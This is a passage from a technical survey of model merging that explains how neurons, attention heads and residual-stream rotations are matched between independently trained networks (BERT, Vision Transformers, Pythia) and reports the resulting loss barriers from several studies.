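| A2, feature 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two features can keep their order or swap. For A1 and B2, keeping the order scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and swapping scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so the pair's score is 1.3 with a swap. The other blocks work the same way:

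| Pair of heads | Features in order | Features swapped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A1–B2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| A2–B1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| A2–B2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pairing the heads in their original order gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Pairing them in the opposite order gives a higher total, 1.3 + 1.3 = 2.6. B2 therefore moves to first place with its two features swapped, and B1 moves to second place unchanged. If we number B's four features from left to right, their new order is 4, 3, 1, 2.

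In this example, matching all four features freely would give the same answer. If the correlation between the second features of A1 and B1 were 0.95 instead of 0.1, however, free matching would score 2.65 by matching A1's features to one feature from each of B's heads. That total is higher than 2.6, but the reordered model would no longer compute what B computed. The two-stage method would still match A1 with B2 and A2 with B1.

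For BERT, with 12 heads of size 64, this means solving 144 small problems and one problem of size 12 per layer. All 144 are necessary, as A1–B2 and A2–B1 are different comparisons. (The pseudocode that Verma and Elbayad print only loops over pairs where B's head number is at least as large as A's, so anyone implementing it should extend the loop.)

The order of features inside a head can differ between the QK and OV circuits. Verma and Elbayad tried finding a separate order for queries and keys, saw no notable difference, and applied the order found from the head outputs to all four matrices (query, key, value and output). This doesn't change B's function in BERT. In a model with rotary position encoding, reordering the queries and keys would generally change the output, so the new order should apply only to the value and output matrices.

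### Five BERTs, ten pairs

Verma and Elbayad took their five BERT models from the MultiBERTs, a set that other researchers had trained. For each of the ten pairs, they measured the loss at 21 evenly spaced points on the interpolation path, including both ends, and defined the barrier as the largest loss on the path minus the mean loss of the two endpoints. They computed the correlations from about 100,000 sentences from books, part of BERT's original training data, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text with 15% of the tokens masked.

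All rows of the following table use aligned feed-forward sublayers. They differ only in how the attention sublayers were treated.

| Attention sublayers | Mean barrier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged without alignment | 4.31 | 0.21 |
| Features reordered within heads, heads kept in order | 4.13 | 0.20 |
| Features matched freely across heads | 3.97 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage matching | 3.71 | 0.23 |

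Two-stage matching did best, and a plot of the raw correlations supports the reason for using it. The blocks with high correlations are scattered, so similar heads do sit at different positions in different models. However, the gaps between neighboring rows are about the size of the standard errors. The comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because every method was tested on the same ten pairs of models, but the pairs aren't independent, since each model appears in four of them.

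A barrier of 3.71 multiplies perplexity by about 40 if the loss uses natural logarithms, as language-model losses normally do. Aligning feed-forward and attention sublayers cut perplexity at the midpoint almost sevenfold compared with plain averaging, but the merged model was still far worse than either original. The result is an upper limit on the barrier, because a better permutation might exist. Verma and Elbayad also don't present it as a test of linear mode connectivity in the sense of the earlier image experiments, which usually trained, aligned and evaluated on the same data.

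Matching raised the average correlation between paired features considerably, but to no more than 0.3 in any layer. Two features that correlate at 0.3 share only 9% of their variance. Some units may have matched very well, but most clearly had no close counterpart. Earlier work had found higher averages for ResNets on images. Verma and Elbayad suggest that the averages for transformers may be low partly because many of their units are rarely active.

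Methods that learn the alignment have since done much better than this early result. In 2026, for example, Li and Shen reported near-zero barriers on Wikipedia text for language models with 160 million parameters.

### Trouble in the residual stream

The barriers above were measured without reordering the residual stream. Verma and Elbayad also tried reordering it, but the results were worse. The whole model must share one permutation of the stream, so they had to choose which layers' activations to compute it from. They tried the vectors just after the embeddings, those after the last layer, and those from all layers together. They also tried a separate permutation at each point where a sublayer's output joins the stream, which gives more freedom but changes the model's function.

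| Order of the stream | Mean barrier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 4.95 | 0.38 |
| Matched after the embeddings | 7.58 | 0.19 |
| Matched after the last layer | 7.41 | 0.18 |
| Matched over all layers | 7.34 | 0.22 |
| Matched separately at each point | 9.38 | 0.49 |

In this test they aligned nothing but the stream, so leaving it as it is should amount to plain averaging.

Verma and Elbayad attribute the result to the limited freedom of a single permutation. That could explain a small gain from matching the stream, but not such a large loss. If two models have unrelated random starts, their existing order is as arbitrary as any other. Leaving it alone should therefore work about as well as shuffling B's stream at random, but the computed permutations did worse than that. Either matching stream coordinates by correlation is harmful in BERT, or the five models share something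 that makes their original order meaningful. One could test this by randomly shuffling one model's stream, adjusting all its weights to match, and measuring the barrier again. A value near 4.95 would suggest that the matching is harmful, and a much higher one would suggest that the models share an order.

A small experiment from 2026 had a different result. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* trained two Llama-style models from different seeds, each with four layers, a residual stream of width 256 and about 10 million parameters. Activation matching with permutations reduced the peak barrier from 1.68 to 0.66, and also allowing sign flips lowered it to 0.42.

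Sign flips help because a correlation of −0.8 is as informative as one of 0.8. The ordinary method treats the negative correlation as a very poor match. The signed method pairs units by the absolute value of their correlation and then flips the negative ones, which RMSNorm permits. About half of the matched pairs were negative, but the paper notes that chance would produce the same share, so this doesn't prove that the matches are real. The lower barrier is better evidence, but it comes from a single pair of small models trained for only 1,000 steps, and models this early in training may be easier to align.

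### After fine-tuning on a task

Verma and Elbayad also fine-tuned each of the five BERTs on the tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and merged the resulting models. These are harder to merge than fine-tuned copies of one model because the BERTs started from different random weights. For each task, the small added output layer started from the same weights in all five models. The researchers computed the correlations on each task's training data and the losses on its validation data. This time they also permuted the residual stream, using the permutation computed after the embeddings, because doing so lowered the barriers slightly.

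| Task | Plain averaging | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.08 |
| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 1.37 ± 0.09 | 1.20 ± 0.11 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.07 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1.31 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.13 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 5.15 ± 0.44 | 4.24 ± 0.35 |
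| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 2.74 ± 0.08 | 1.93 ± 0.11 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |

Six of the eight barriers fell and two rose. Only the drop for MRPC is large compared with the standard errors, so these results are fairly weak support for the method.

The loss curves also have odd shapes that a single barrier figure doesn't capture. On some tasks, the aligned path has a lower peak than the plain one but a higher loss elsewhere. On several, the loss falls below that of both endpoints at around λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.85, with a hump between them. Verma and Elbayad measured only losses, so the table doesn't show how many answers the merged models got right.

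### Letting one neuron match several

If most neurons have no close counterpart, perhaps forcing them into one-to-one pairs is a mistake. Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, extended Singh and Jaggi's soft matching to transformers. They replace the permutation with a table T of non-negative shares, which minimizes

sum of T_ij × cost_ij − λ_s × entropy(T),

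where the cost is again the distance between two neurons' activations or weights. The entropy term rewards spreading the shares out. At λ_s = 0 the result is an ordinary permutation, which Imfeld and colleagues call hard matching. As λ_s grows, all the shares become equal.

They tested this on Vision Transformers trained from different seeds. On CIFAR-10, merging two models with accuracies of about 92% gave the following, without any further training:

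| Merging method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7.6% |
| Hard matching by activations | 24.5% |
| Soft matching by weights | 57.2% |
| Soft matching by activations | 60.9% |

Soft matching is clearly better here, whereas hard matching was best for a ResNet. But with five merged models, its lead over hard matching shrank to only 3.3 percentage points (46.6% against 43.3%).

It is also unclear how much the matching itself contributes. Imfeld and colleagues tried making the shares completely equal, which replaces every neuron in B with the same average of its whole layer and removes any correspondence between individual neurons. The merged model still reached 47%, compared with 10% when they merged a trained model with a random one in the same way. The trained B must therefore have contributed something that didn't depend on knowing which neuron matches which. The pattern was even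 stronger for BERT, where the loss kept improving as the shares became more equal, and completely soft matching was best.

### The price of soft matching

Soft matching does not preserve B's function. Suppose a head has two features and T has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1) have a score of 0, but multiplying both by T raises it to 0.32. A permutation would leave the score unchanged, because TTᵀ would be the identity. Mixing feed-forward units before a GELU also changes the output.

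Even hard matching is not a true symmetry. Imfeld and colleagues match features across heads, which can scatter one head's features among several others. Where a sublayer's output joins the residual stream, they average the two incoming matchings, and the average of two different permutations is not a permutation. Verma and Elbayad criticize earlier transformer merging on this ground. Because of these problems, the low score for hard matching in the table above is not a fair test of what valid permutations can do.

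For the same reason, these results don't measure the barrier between A and B. A path from A to a transformed B says something about connectivity only if the transformed B is still as good as the original. Soft matching is better seen as a way to find a good starting point for more training, and on harder datasets it needs that training badly:

| Dataset | Best original model | Soft merge, no training | Soft merge, fine-tuned | Plain average, fine-tuned | Ensemble |
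|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two models | 64.9% | 13.3% | 65.8% | 64.9% | 68.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, five models | 45.3% | 3.0% | 45.9% | 38.8% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet, two models | 75.3% | not given | 75.8% | 67.8% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, fine-tuning took 8 to 10 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the original training. On CIFAR-100, it took between 10 and 200 passes, compared with 2,500. The fine-tuned merged model slightly outperformed both originals. It takes half as much compute to run as an ensemble of the two, though the ensemble was more accurate. The originals did not get the extra training, so part of the small gain over them may come from fine-tuning rather than the merge. The gain over a plain average fine-tuned in the same way is more convincing, especially on ImageNet, where it is eight percentage points.

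For six-layer BERTs, the merged model had a loss of 2.22 after two passes of fine-tuning, compared with 2.95 for a plain average and between 1.61 and 1.81 for the original models. After 14 passes of fine-tuning on GLUE tasks, the merged model slightly outperformed its parent on seven of nine tasks.

Unlike a permutation matrix, the T used in soft matching can be rectangular, which makes it possible to merge models of different widths. Imfeld and colleagues merged a Vision Transformer into another half its width and raised the smaller model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.2% to 64.1% after fine-tuning.

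### Which data and which layers

Computing the correlations on more text doesn't seem to help much. Verma and Elbayad varied the number of sentences and found no clear trend in the barrier. They suspect that the kind of text matters more than the amount, but didn't test this systematically.

Imfeld and colleagues did find that content affects matching for images. Their Vision Transformers divide a CIFAR image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, each of which becomes a token. Matching worked best when they used only the central 6 × 6 patches, where the object usually is, apparently because background tokens add noise to the comparison.

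The measured similarity of attention heads also depends on prompt length. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models of 26 designs from different random seeds, with 50 runs for most designs and 5 for those the size of the smallest GPT-2. They matched each head in one model to the most similar head in the same layer of another, using the cosine similarity of their attention patterns (the weights that softmax produces), averaged over a set of prompts. This similarity fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so very short prompts may make heads look more alike than they are.

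Attention patterns are convenient to compare because they don't depend on the order of features inside a head or on any other change to the QK circuit that preserves the attention scores. But they don't reflect the OV circuit, so two heads can attend to the same tokens and extract different information from them. Recording the heads' outputs, as Verma and Elbayad do, captures some of both circuits but requires matching the features first.

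Similarity between matched heads depends strongly on depth. In an eight-layer model, Bali and colleagues found an average similarity of about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, with a recovery toward the end. Allowing matches from other layers raised these figures only slightly, and most of the best matches came from the same depth. So restricting the search to corresponding layers, as weight averaging requires, lowers similarity only slightly, but heads in the middle layers are the most likely to lack a good match. These figures also somewhat overstate how well a permutation could match the heads, because several heads in A may choose the same head in B, while a permutation must give each head its own partner.

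Bali and colleagues found that heads were considerably more consistent across seeds when they trained with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, than with plain Adam. They also found the residual stream much more stable across seeds than the heads. This need not conflict with the failure to match BERT's stream coordinate by coordinate, because two streams can carry the same information along different directions.

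### Models that differ in more than the seed

Two recent papers apply activation matching to models trained on different data. *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (Ritter-Gutierrez, Lee and colleagues, 2025) merges HuBERT, a speech model, with MERT, a music model. Both models have the same architecture, with convolutional layers followed by a transformer. The paper matches features on 5,000 speech clips and 5,000 music clips, and uses the two-stage method for the attention heads.

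The merged models were scored on speech, music and other sound tasks. A model that matched the better of the two originals on every task would score 1,000 points.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| HuBERT alone | 942.8 |
| Equal average, not aligned | 476.6 |
| 90% HuBERT and 10% MERT, not aligned | 938.1 |
| 90% HuBERT and 10% MERT, aligned | 957.7 |

Alignment added 19.5 points at the 90/10 mixture. (The abstract's 14.83 points over "linear interpolation" is actually the margin over HuBERT alone.) The paper gives no aligned result for the equal average, which would be a better test of alignment because a mixture with 90% HuBERT stays close to HuBERT and works tolerably without alignment.

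Reordering the query, key and value matrices as well lowered the score to 928.5, below the unaligned mixture. Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment should be selective. The score may also have dropped because some of their changes don't preserve MERT's function. For example, they describe reordering only the second feed-forward matrix, but a valid reordering of hidden units has to change both feed-forward matrices.

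They found that the matching moved more than 99% of the channels in nearly every layer, and they read this as a sign that the deeper representations diverge. But a random permutation leaves only one channel in place on average, so any two unrelated orderings would give a similar result. More surprisingly, 69% of the channels in the first convolutional layer stayed in place. They suggest that both models learned the same basic sound features, which would explain why the channels have good matches but not why the matches are in the same positions. A shared starting point for that layer would explain the positions, as would many near-silent channels whose placement barely affected the matching score. Either way, the result casts some doubt on how independent the two models are.

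Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, merged language models of different sizes, mostly from the Llama family. They used soft matching, with one minus the correlation as the distance, first between the features of every pair of layers and then between the layers themselves. Because the matching is soft, a layer in the small model can draw on several layers of the large one.

They change only the most active neurons of the small model and move these only slightly toward the transported weights. Changing 5% to 15% of the neurons worked best, and changing more hurt performance in several categories. Merging an 8-billion-parameter model into a 1-billion-parameter Malaysian one raised the smaller model's accuracy on a Malay knowledge test by 2 to 4 percentage points without further training, and by 3 to 7 points with it. After the same further training, a 1-billion-parameter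 source model improved accuracy nearly as much as the larger one.

The main experiments compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, but not with a merge that uses a scrambled matching, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from pairing the right neurons.

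## Matching neurons and attention heads by their weights

Two hidden units that perform the same function should have similar weights as well as similar activations. Weight matching pairs the units of models A and B by their incoming and outgoing weights. It doesn't run either model on any data, so it takes little compute and works even when the training data is private. However, a unit's weights connect it to specific units in neighboring layers, so two units can be compared only once those layers are in the same order in both models.

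### One layer at a time

Take a plain network with L weight matrices, and let P_ℓ be the permutation of B's hidden layer ℓ. Reordering turns B's matrix W_ℓᴮ into P_{ℓ−1}ᵀW_ℓᴮP_ℓ. P₀ and P_L are identity matrices, because inputs and outputs have a fixed order. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the permutations that minimize the squared distance between A's weights and B's reordered weights. Reordering doesn't change the sum of B's squared weights, so this is the same as maximizing

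sum over ℓ of ⟨W_ℓᴬ, P_{ℓ−1}ᵀW_ℓᴮP_ℓ⟩,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results.

With one hidden layer, the problem is easy. P₁ reorders only the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second, so finding the best pairing is a single linear assignment problem, as in activation matching. With two or more hidden layers, one permutation reorders the rows of a middle matrix and another reorders its columns, so the best pairing in one layer depends on the pairing in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this joint problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm always solves it. They also prove that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists assume, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total within a constant factor of the best one.

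They get around this by changing one permutation at a time. With all the others fixed, the similarity between B's unit j and A's unit i is entry (j, i) of

S = (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀP_{ℓ−1}W_ℓᴬ + W_{ℓ+1}ᴮP_{ℓ+1}(W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀ.

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. The algorithm is:

1. Start with every permutation equal to the identity.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order. At each one, compute S from the current permutations of the neighboring layers and solve the assignment problem.
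3. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

The matching usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. It always stops, because no step lowers the total and there are only finitely many permutations, but it can stop before reaching the best ones. Suppose two networks each have two hidden layers of two units. Swapping the units of the first hidden layer adds 1 to the first matrix's contribution to the total, and swapping those of the second adds 1 to the last matrix's. The middle matrix is the identity in both networks, so it contributes 2 if both layers have the same order and 0 otherwise. If the search starts with neither layer swapped, it stops there, because swapping either layer alone lowers the total by 1, even though swapping both would raise it by 2.

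| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Swapped | Kept | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Kept | Swapped | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Swapped | Swapped | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

The search starts at a total of 2 and never reaches 4, because either swap alone lowers the total. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) use a different solver in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*. It optimizes all layers together, and they think it may find better solutions.

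### Adding a rotation of the residual stream

In a transformer, the hidden layers of two feed-forward sublayers are never direct neighbors, since the residual stream always lies between them. What couples them is the orientation of the stream. After the normalization layers have been rewritten, B's stream can rotate freely, and Theus and colleagues extend weight matching to find that rotation. Li and Shen use almost the same procedure:

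1. **Rotation.** Collect the weights that read from or write to the stream into a matrix Rᴬ for A and Rᴮ for B, with one vector of the stream's width per row. Find the orthogonal matrix G that minimizes ‖Rᴬ − RᴮG‖².
2. **Heads.** In each layer, compute a distance between every head of A and every head of B, and solve an assignment problem.
3. **Feed-forward units.** In each layer, find the permutation P that maximizes ⟨W₁ᴬ, GᵀW₁ᴮP⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, PᵀW₂ᴮG⟩.
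4. Repeat the three steps until the result settles.

Step 1 is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since G preserves lengths, minimizing the distance means maximizing ⟨G, (Rᴮ)ᵀRᴬ⟩. Let UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of (Rᴮ)ᵀRᴬ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries σᵢ. The inner product is then the sum of σᵢzᵢᵢ, where zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀGV. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity, which gives G = UVᵀ.

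For example, suppose A embeds two tokens as (1, 0) and (0, 1), while B embeds them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn makes B's embeddings equal to A's. No permutation can do this, because swapping the coordinates gives (1, 0) and (0, −1), which leaves the second token with the wrong sign.

Step 1 depends partly on step 3. Rows of the embedding matrix are comparable from the start because each belongs to the same token in both models, but rows that belong to hidden units are comparable only after step 3 has paired the units. This is a good reason to repeat the steps. For Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, Theus and colleagues found that the barrier fell steadily over about five rounds. When they replaced the rotation with a permutation of the stream, further rounds brought no significant improvement.

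Once G is fixed, step 3 is an ordinary assignment problem that can be solved exactly. Only choosing the rotation and permutations jointly is hard.

### Why heads are compared by their circuits

Comparing the raw query and key matrices of two heads can be misleading, because inserting any invertible matrix M and its inverse between them leaves the attention scores unchanged. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number. Head A has a query weight of 1 and a key weight of 1, head B1 has 10 and 0.1, and head B2 has 1 and 0.5. The scores depend only on the product of the two weights, so B1 produces the same scores as A, while B2 produces scores half as large even though its raw weights are closer to A's.

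| Pair | Squared distance between raw weights | Squared distance between products |
|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 81.81 | 0 |
| A and B2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

B1 computes exactly what A computes, but the raw weights favor B2. The products give the right answer, because M cancels in them. Theus and colleagues therefore define the distance between two heads as

‖QKᵢᴬ − GᵀQKⱼᴮG‖² + ‖OVᵢᴬ − GᵀOVⱼᴮG‖²,

where QK and OV are the products of the head's matrices. These products are large, but there is no need to write them out. The inner product of two QK circuits equals the trace of ((W_Qᴬ)ᵀW_Qᴮ)((W_Kᴮ)ᵀW_Kᴬ), which needs only matrices of the head's size (with B's matrices already rotated by Gᵀ).

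After pairing the heads, one still has to choose M before averaging. Li and Shen say that the matrices inside each head have a closed-form solution, but they don't give it. The solution is easy to derive when M is a rotation. A rotation equals its own inverse transpose, so it acts on queries and keys in the same way. This is again a Procrustes problem, solved by applying the decomposition to (W_Qᴮ)ᵀW_Qᴬ + (W_Kᴮ)ᵀW_Kᴬ. However, a rotation can't undo a difference in scale, such as the factor of 10 between A and B1. Binchi Zhang and colleagues (2025) study rotations as a tool for fusing transformers in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*.

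### Merging the circuits instead of the matrices

One can also merge the products themselves, which avoids having to choose M. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* for models fine-tuned on different tasks from one pretrained model. Their method needs no labels or gradient descent, but unlike weight matching, it needs a small set of calibration inputs for each task.

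The method works through the merged model from input to output. At each component, it finds one operator whose outputs are close to that component's outputs in every fine-tuned model. The operators are the QK product, the OV product, ordinary weight matrices, and the gain and offset of LayerNorm. A second term in the objective keeps the merged operator close to the originals, mainly along the directions in which the calibration inputs lie. Each component's output is linear in its operator, so a least-squares formula gives the solution.

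The method merges components in sequence because each merge changes the inputs to later components. Maurya and colleagues feed each merged operator the activations of the partly merged model, but keep the original models' outputs as the target. Later components can then correct some of the errors from earlier merges.

Finally, the method uses a singular value decomposition to split each merged product back into two matrices. A head of size 64 can represent products of rank at most 64, but combining two such products can give a rank of up to 128. One can either drop the weakest directions or give the merged model larger heads, which makes it slower to run. Maurya and colleagues report better results than earlier training-free methods for image, text and billion-parameter language models, even without larger heads.

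None of this is evidence about independently trained models, which would first need the rotation and head pairing described above. Averaging products gives a different model from averaging weights, so a good merge made this way would not establish linear mode connectivity.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward sublayer with many, called experts. A small router scores each expert for every token, and often only the few highest-scoring experts process that token. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) studies linear mode connectivity in these models.

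Mixture-of-experts models add another level of reordering. The experts can go in any order, provided that the router's columns move with them, and the hidden units inside each expert can be reordered as before. Heads and the features inside them are nested in the same way, so the two-stage method that Verma and Elbayad used for heads is the natural approach. With 64 experts per layer, it requires solving 4,096 small assignment problems per layer, one for each pair of experts across the two models.

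The router has its own harmless ambiguity. Adding the same vector to all of its columns changes every expert's score by the same amount, so the softmax and the choice of top experts stay the same. The shift also doesn't affect which pairing of router columns has the smallest total squared distance, because it changes the total by the same amount for every pairing. After averaging, the shift is still common to every column, so it remains harmless. Routing may still cause trouble if only the top experts process a token, because a small error in the averaged router can send the token to an expert that neither original router would have chosen.

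### Good results on small models, poor ones on public checkpoints

Theus and colleagues tested weight matching on models they trained themselves. The Vision Transformers had 6 layers and a residual stream of width 256, and were trained from four random seeds. The language models were two small GPT-2-style transformers with 6 layers and width 512, trained on books.

| Loss barrier | Plain averaging | Activation matching | Weight matching |
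|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 2.11 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 style, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 4.04 | 1.57 |

Weight matching removed 64% to 79% of the loss barrier without data, far more than activation matching did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because activation matching used Verma and Elbayad's permutations while weight matching could also rotate the residual stream. A barrier of 1.57 still multiplies perplexity by almost 5. Theus and colleagues also matched Vision Transformers of widths 256 and 512, but the loss rose notably near the smaller model.

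Li and Shen then tried weight matching on public checkpoints and got very different results. They measured the barriers on ImageNet for the Vision Transformers and on Wikipedia text for the Pythia language models.

| Loss barrier | Plain averaging | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 |
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 |
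| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 |

Weight matching gave a large improvement only for the smallest Pythia model. For Pythia-410M, it nearly doubled the worst perplexity on the path, from about 3,450 to about 6,650.

The figures for Vision Transformers are weaker evidence against weight matching than they seem. A model that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9. The merged models do about that badly or worse, since their loss is the endpoints' own loss plus a barrier near 6.5. Weight matching may have brought the two models somewhat closer without lifting the midpoint above chance, in which case the barrier would hardly change. This explanation doesn't apply to the larger Pythia models, where the loss at the midpoint was well below that of uniform guessing and there was plenty of room for improvement.

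### What weight matching lines up

Knowing what weight matching achieves when it works helps explain why it might work on one set of models and fail on another. Ito and colleagues show that its success does not come from bringing the two sets of weights close together, at least in the networks they studied, which were multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks) and two convolutional image networks.

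| Network and data | Reduction in distance | Barrier at the midpoint | Barrier predicted from closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 7.52 |

Even where the barrier almost vanished, the distance between A and the permuted B had shrunk by only 7% to 20%. (A negative barrier means the merged network was better than the average of its parents.) The last column is a second-order Taylor estimate from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two endpoints. It would be accurate if the models were close together, but it is very inaccurate for the convolutional networks, so those models are not close together.

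Ito and colleagues explain this using the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, W = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each term takes the part of the input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value sᵢ and sends it out along the direction uᵢ. Across ten training runs, the singular values in the hidden layers were nearly identical, but the directions differed. A permutation can change these directions but not the singular values. In these terms, the weight-matching objective multiplies the agreement between term i of A and term j of B by sᵢsⱼ, so weight matching mostly lines up the directions with large singular values.

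They measured this with a score that equals 1 when all the directions agree. Matching raised the score from almost zero, and the increase was larger when they counted only directions whose singular value exceeded 30% of the largest. The score was still at most about 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet-20, so the alignment is partial even where merging succeeds.

Partial alignment can be enough because, as Ito and colleagues found, the inputs to a hidden layer lie mostly along the leading directions. If these directions match in A and B, their layers produce similar outputs on real data, however much the remaining weights differ. Activation matching produced nearly the same pattern of alignment.

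### Why the public checkpoints may resist

A lack of good alignments between these pairs of checkpoints can't explain the conflicting results. When Li and Shen later started from weight matching and trained the continuous symmetries to lower the loss, the barriers fell sharply for the same pairs, so good alignments exist that weight matching fails to find. The two studies also define the barrier slightly differently, but the definitions agree at the midpoint, so that can't explain the conflict either.

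Model size alone does not explain how well weight matching works. Pythia-14M has 6 layers, like the GPT-2-style models of Theus and colleagues, and a narrower residual stream, but weight matching removed only 17% of its barrier. Li and Shen suggest that small misalignments add up over many layers, which is plausible for a 24-layer model but much less so for Pythia-14M. Narrow models may have a separate problem, since Ainsworth and colleagues found that wider image networks were easier to connect.

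Training data is a more promising candidate. The models of Theus and colleagues differed only in their random seed. In Li and Shen's Vision Transformer pair, one model first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and the other only on ImageNet-1k. In their Pythia pair, one model trained on the Pile, a text collection, and the other on a version without duplicates. Some evidence from image networks suggests that different data need not prevent merging. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100 with opposite class imbalances, one with 80% of the examples from half of the classes and 20% from the other half, and the other the reverse. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss on the combined data than either original, though not a higher accuracy. Removing duplicates from the Pile also seems a milder change than reversing the class imbalance.

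The length and settings of training differ too. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the small GPT-2-style models were trained on five passes through a collection of books. Ito and colleagues link stronger weight decay and higher learning rates to fewer large singular values, which makes the leading directions easier to align. They showed this for image networks. Public checkpoints were trained with various recipes.

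Ito's account, in which weight matching succeeds when the directions with the largest weights are also the ones that matter most for the data, suggests another possibility. If large pretrained transformers have large weights along directions that matter little for typical text, the rotation will favor the wrong directions. In the embedding matrix, for example, a rare token's row counts as much as a common token's row with the same norm. Measuring the overlap between inputs and leading singular directions in Pythia would test this.

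Pythia's rotary position encoding adds another complication. The product W_QW_Kᵀ gives a head's scores only for tokens at distance zero, so two heads with similar products may behave differently at longer distances. This can't fully explain the failure, because the Vision Transformers also failed and have no rotary encoding.

Neither study varied data, training length, depth or position encoding one at a time, so these explanations remain untested. There is better evidence about which part of the alignment goes wrong. Theus and colleagues found that further training on the loss mainly adjusted the rotation of the stream and left the permutations of heads and feed-forward units essentially unchanged. Li and Shen also report that no pairing changed when they let the permutations vary. This suggests that the problem is in the rotation, but gradient descent is poor at changing discrete choices,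 so the permutations may be less accurate than they look. Adjustments to the rotation of close to 45 degrees are substantial, since a vector turned by 45 degrees has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its original direction. Theus and colleagues nevertheless describe the adjustments as minor because most of the angles were below 45 degrees.

### Carrying an alignment over to a third model

A low barrier between networks A and B doesn't guarantee that B's new order is useful for anything else. Ito and colleagues tested this by aligning B and a third network, C, to A and then measuring the barrier between B and C, which they had not matched directly. They compared weight matching with permutations learned by minimizing the loss at the midpoint.

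Learned permutations also gave low barriers to A, but apparently for a different reason. For ResNet-20, the barrier was 0.12, even though the permutation left the distance between the weights unchanged and the alignment score of the leading directions was only 0.01. The low barrier seems to depend on the shape of the loss around one particular pair, so B and C need not align with each other.

With weight matching, the leading directions of B and C were clearly aligned with each other, and the barrier between the two networks was lower than with learned permutations. This would be expected if both networks had aligned with A's directions. However, the weaker their alignment with A, the less reason there is to expect them to align with each other, because two vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a third can easily be perpendicular.

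The comparison matters for the strong form of the permutation conjecture, which requires one permutation per network that works with all the others. It also matters for merging more than two models, where aligning every network to A makes the result depend on the choice of A. Crisostomi's C²M³ algorithm avoids choosing a reference by mapping all the networks into a shared space and averaging them there. Its alignments are cycle-consistent, so mapping from A to B to C and back to A returns every unit to its original place. Cycle consistency doesn't guarantee a low barrier between every pair, which also depends on how similar the networks' units are.

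## Learning the alignment from the loss of the averaged model

Learned matching freezes the weights of models A and B, treats the alignment as trainable numbers, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the models interpolated between A and B perform well. Activation matching and weight matching instead choose an alignment by how similar the parts of the two models are, without running the averaged model. Ainsworth and colleagues used learned matching to find permutations for image networks. Theus and colleagues extended it to transformers and added a trainable rotation of the residual stream.

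### The training loop

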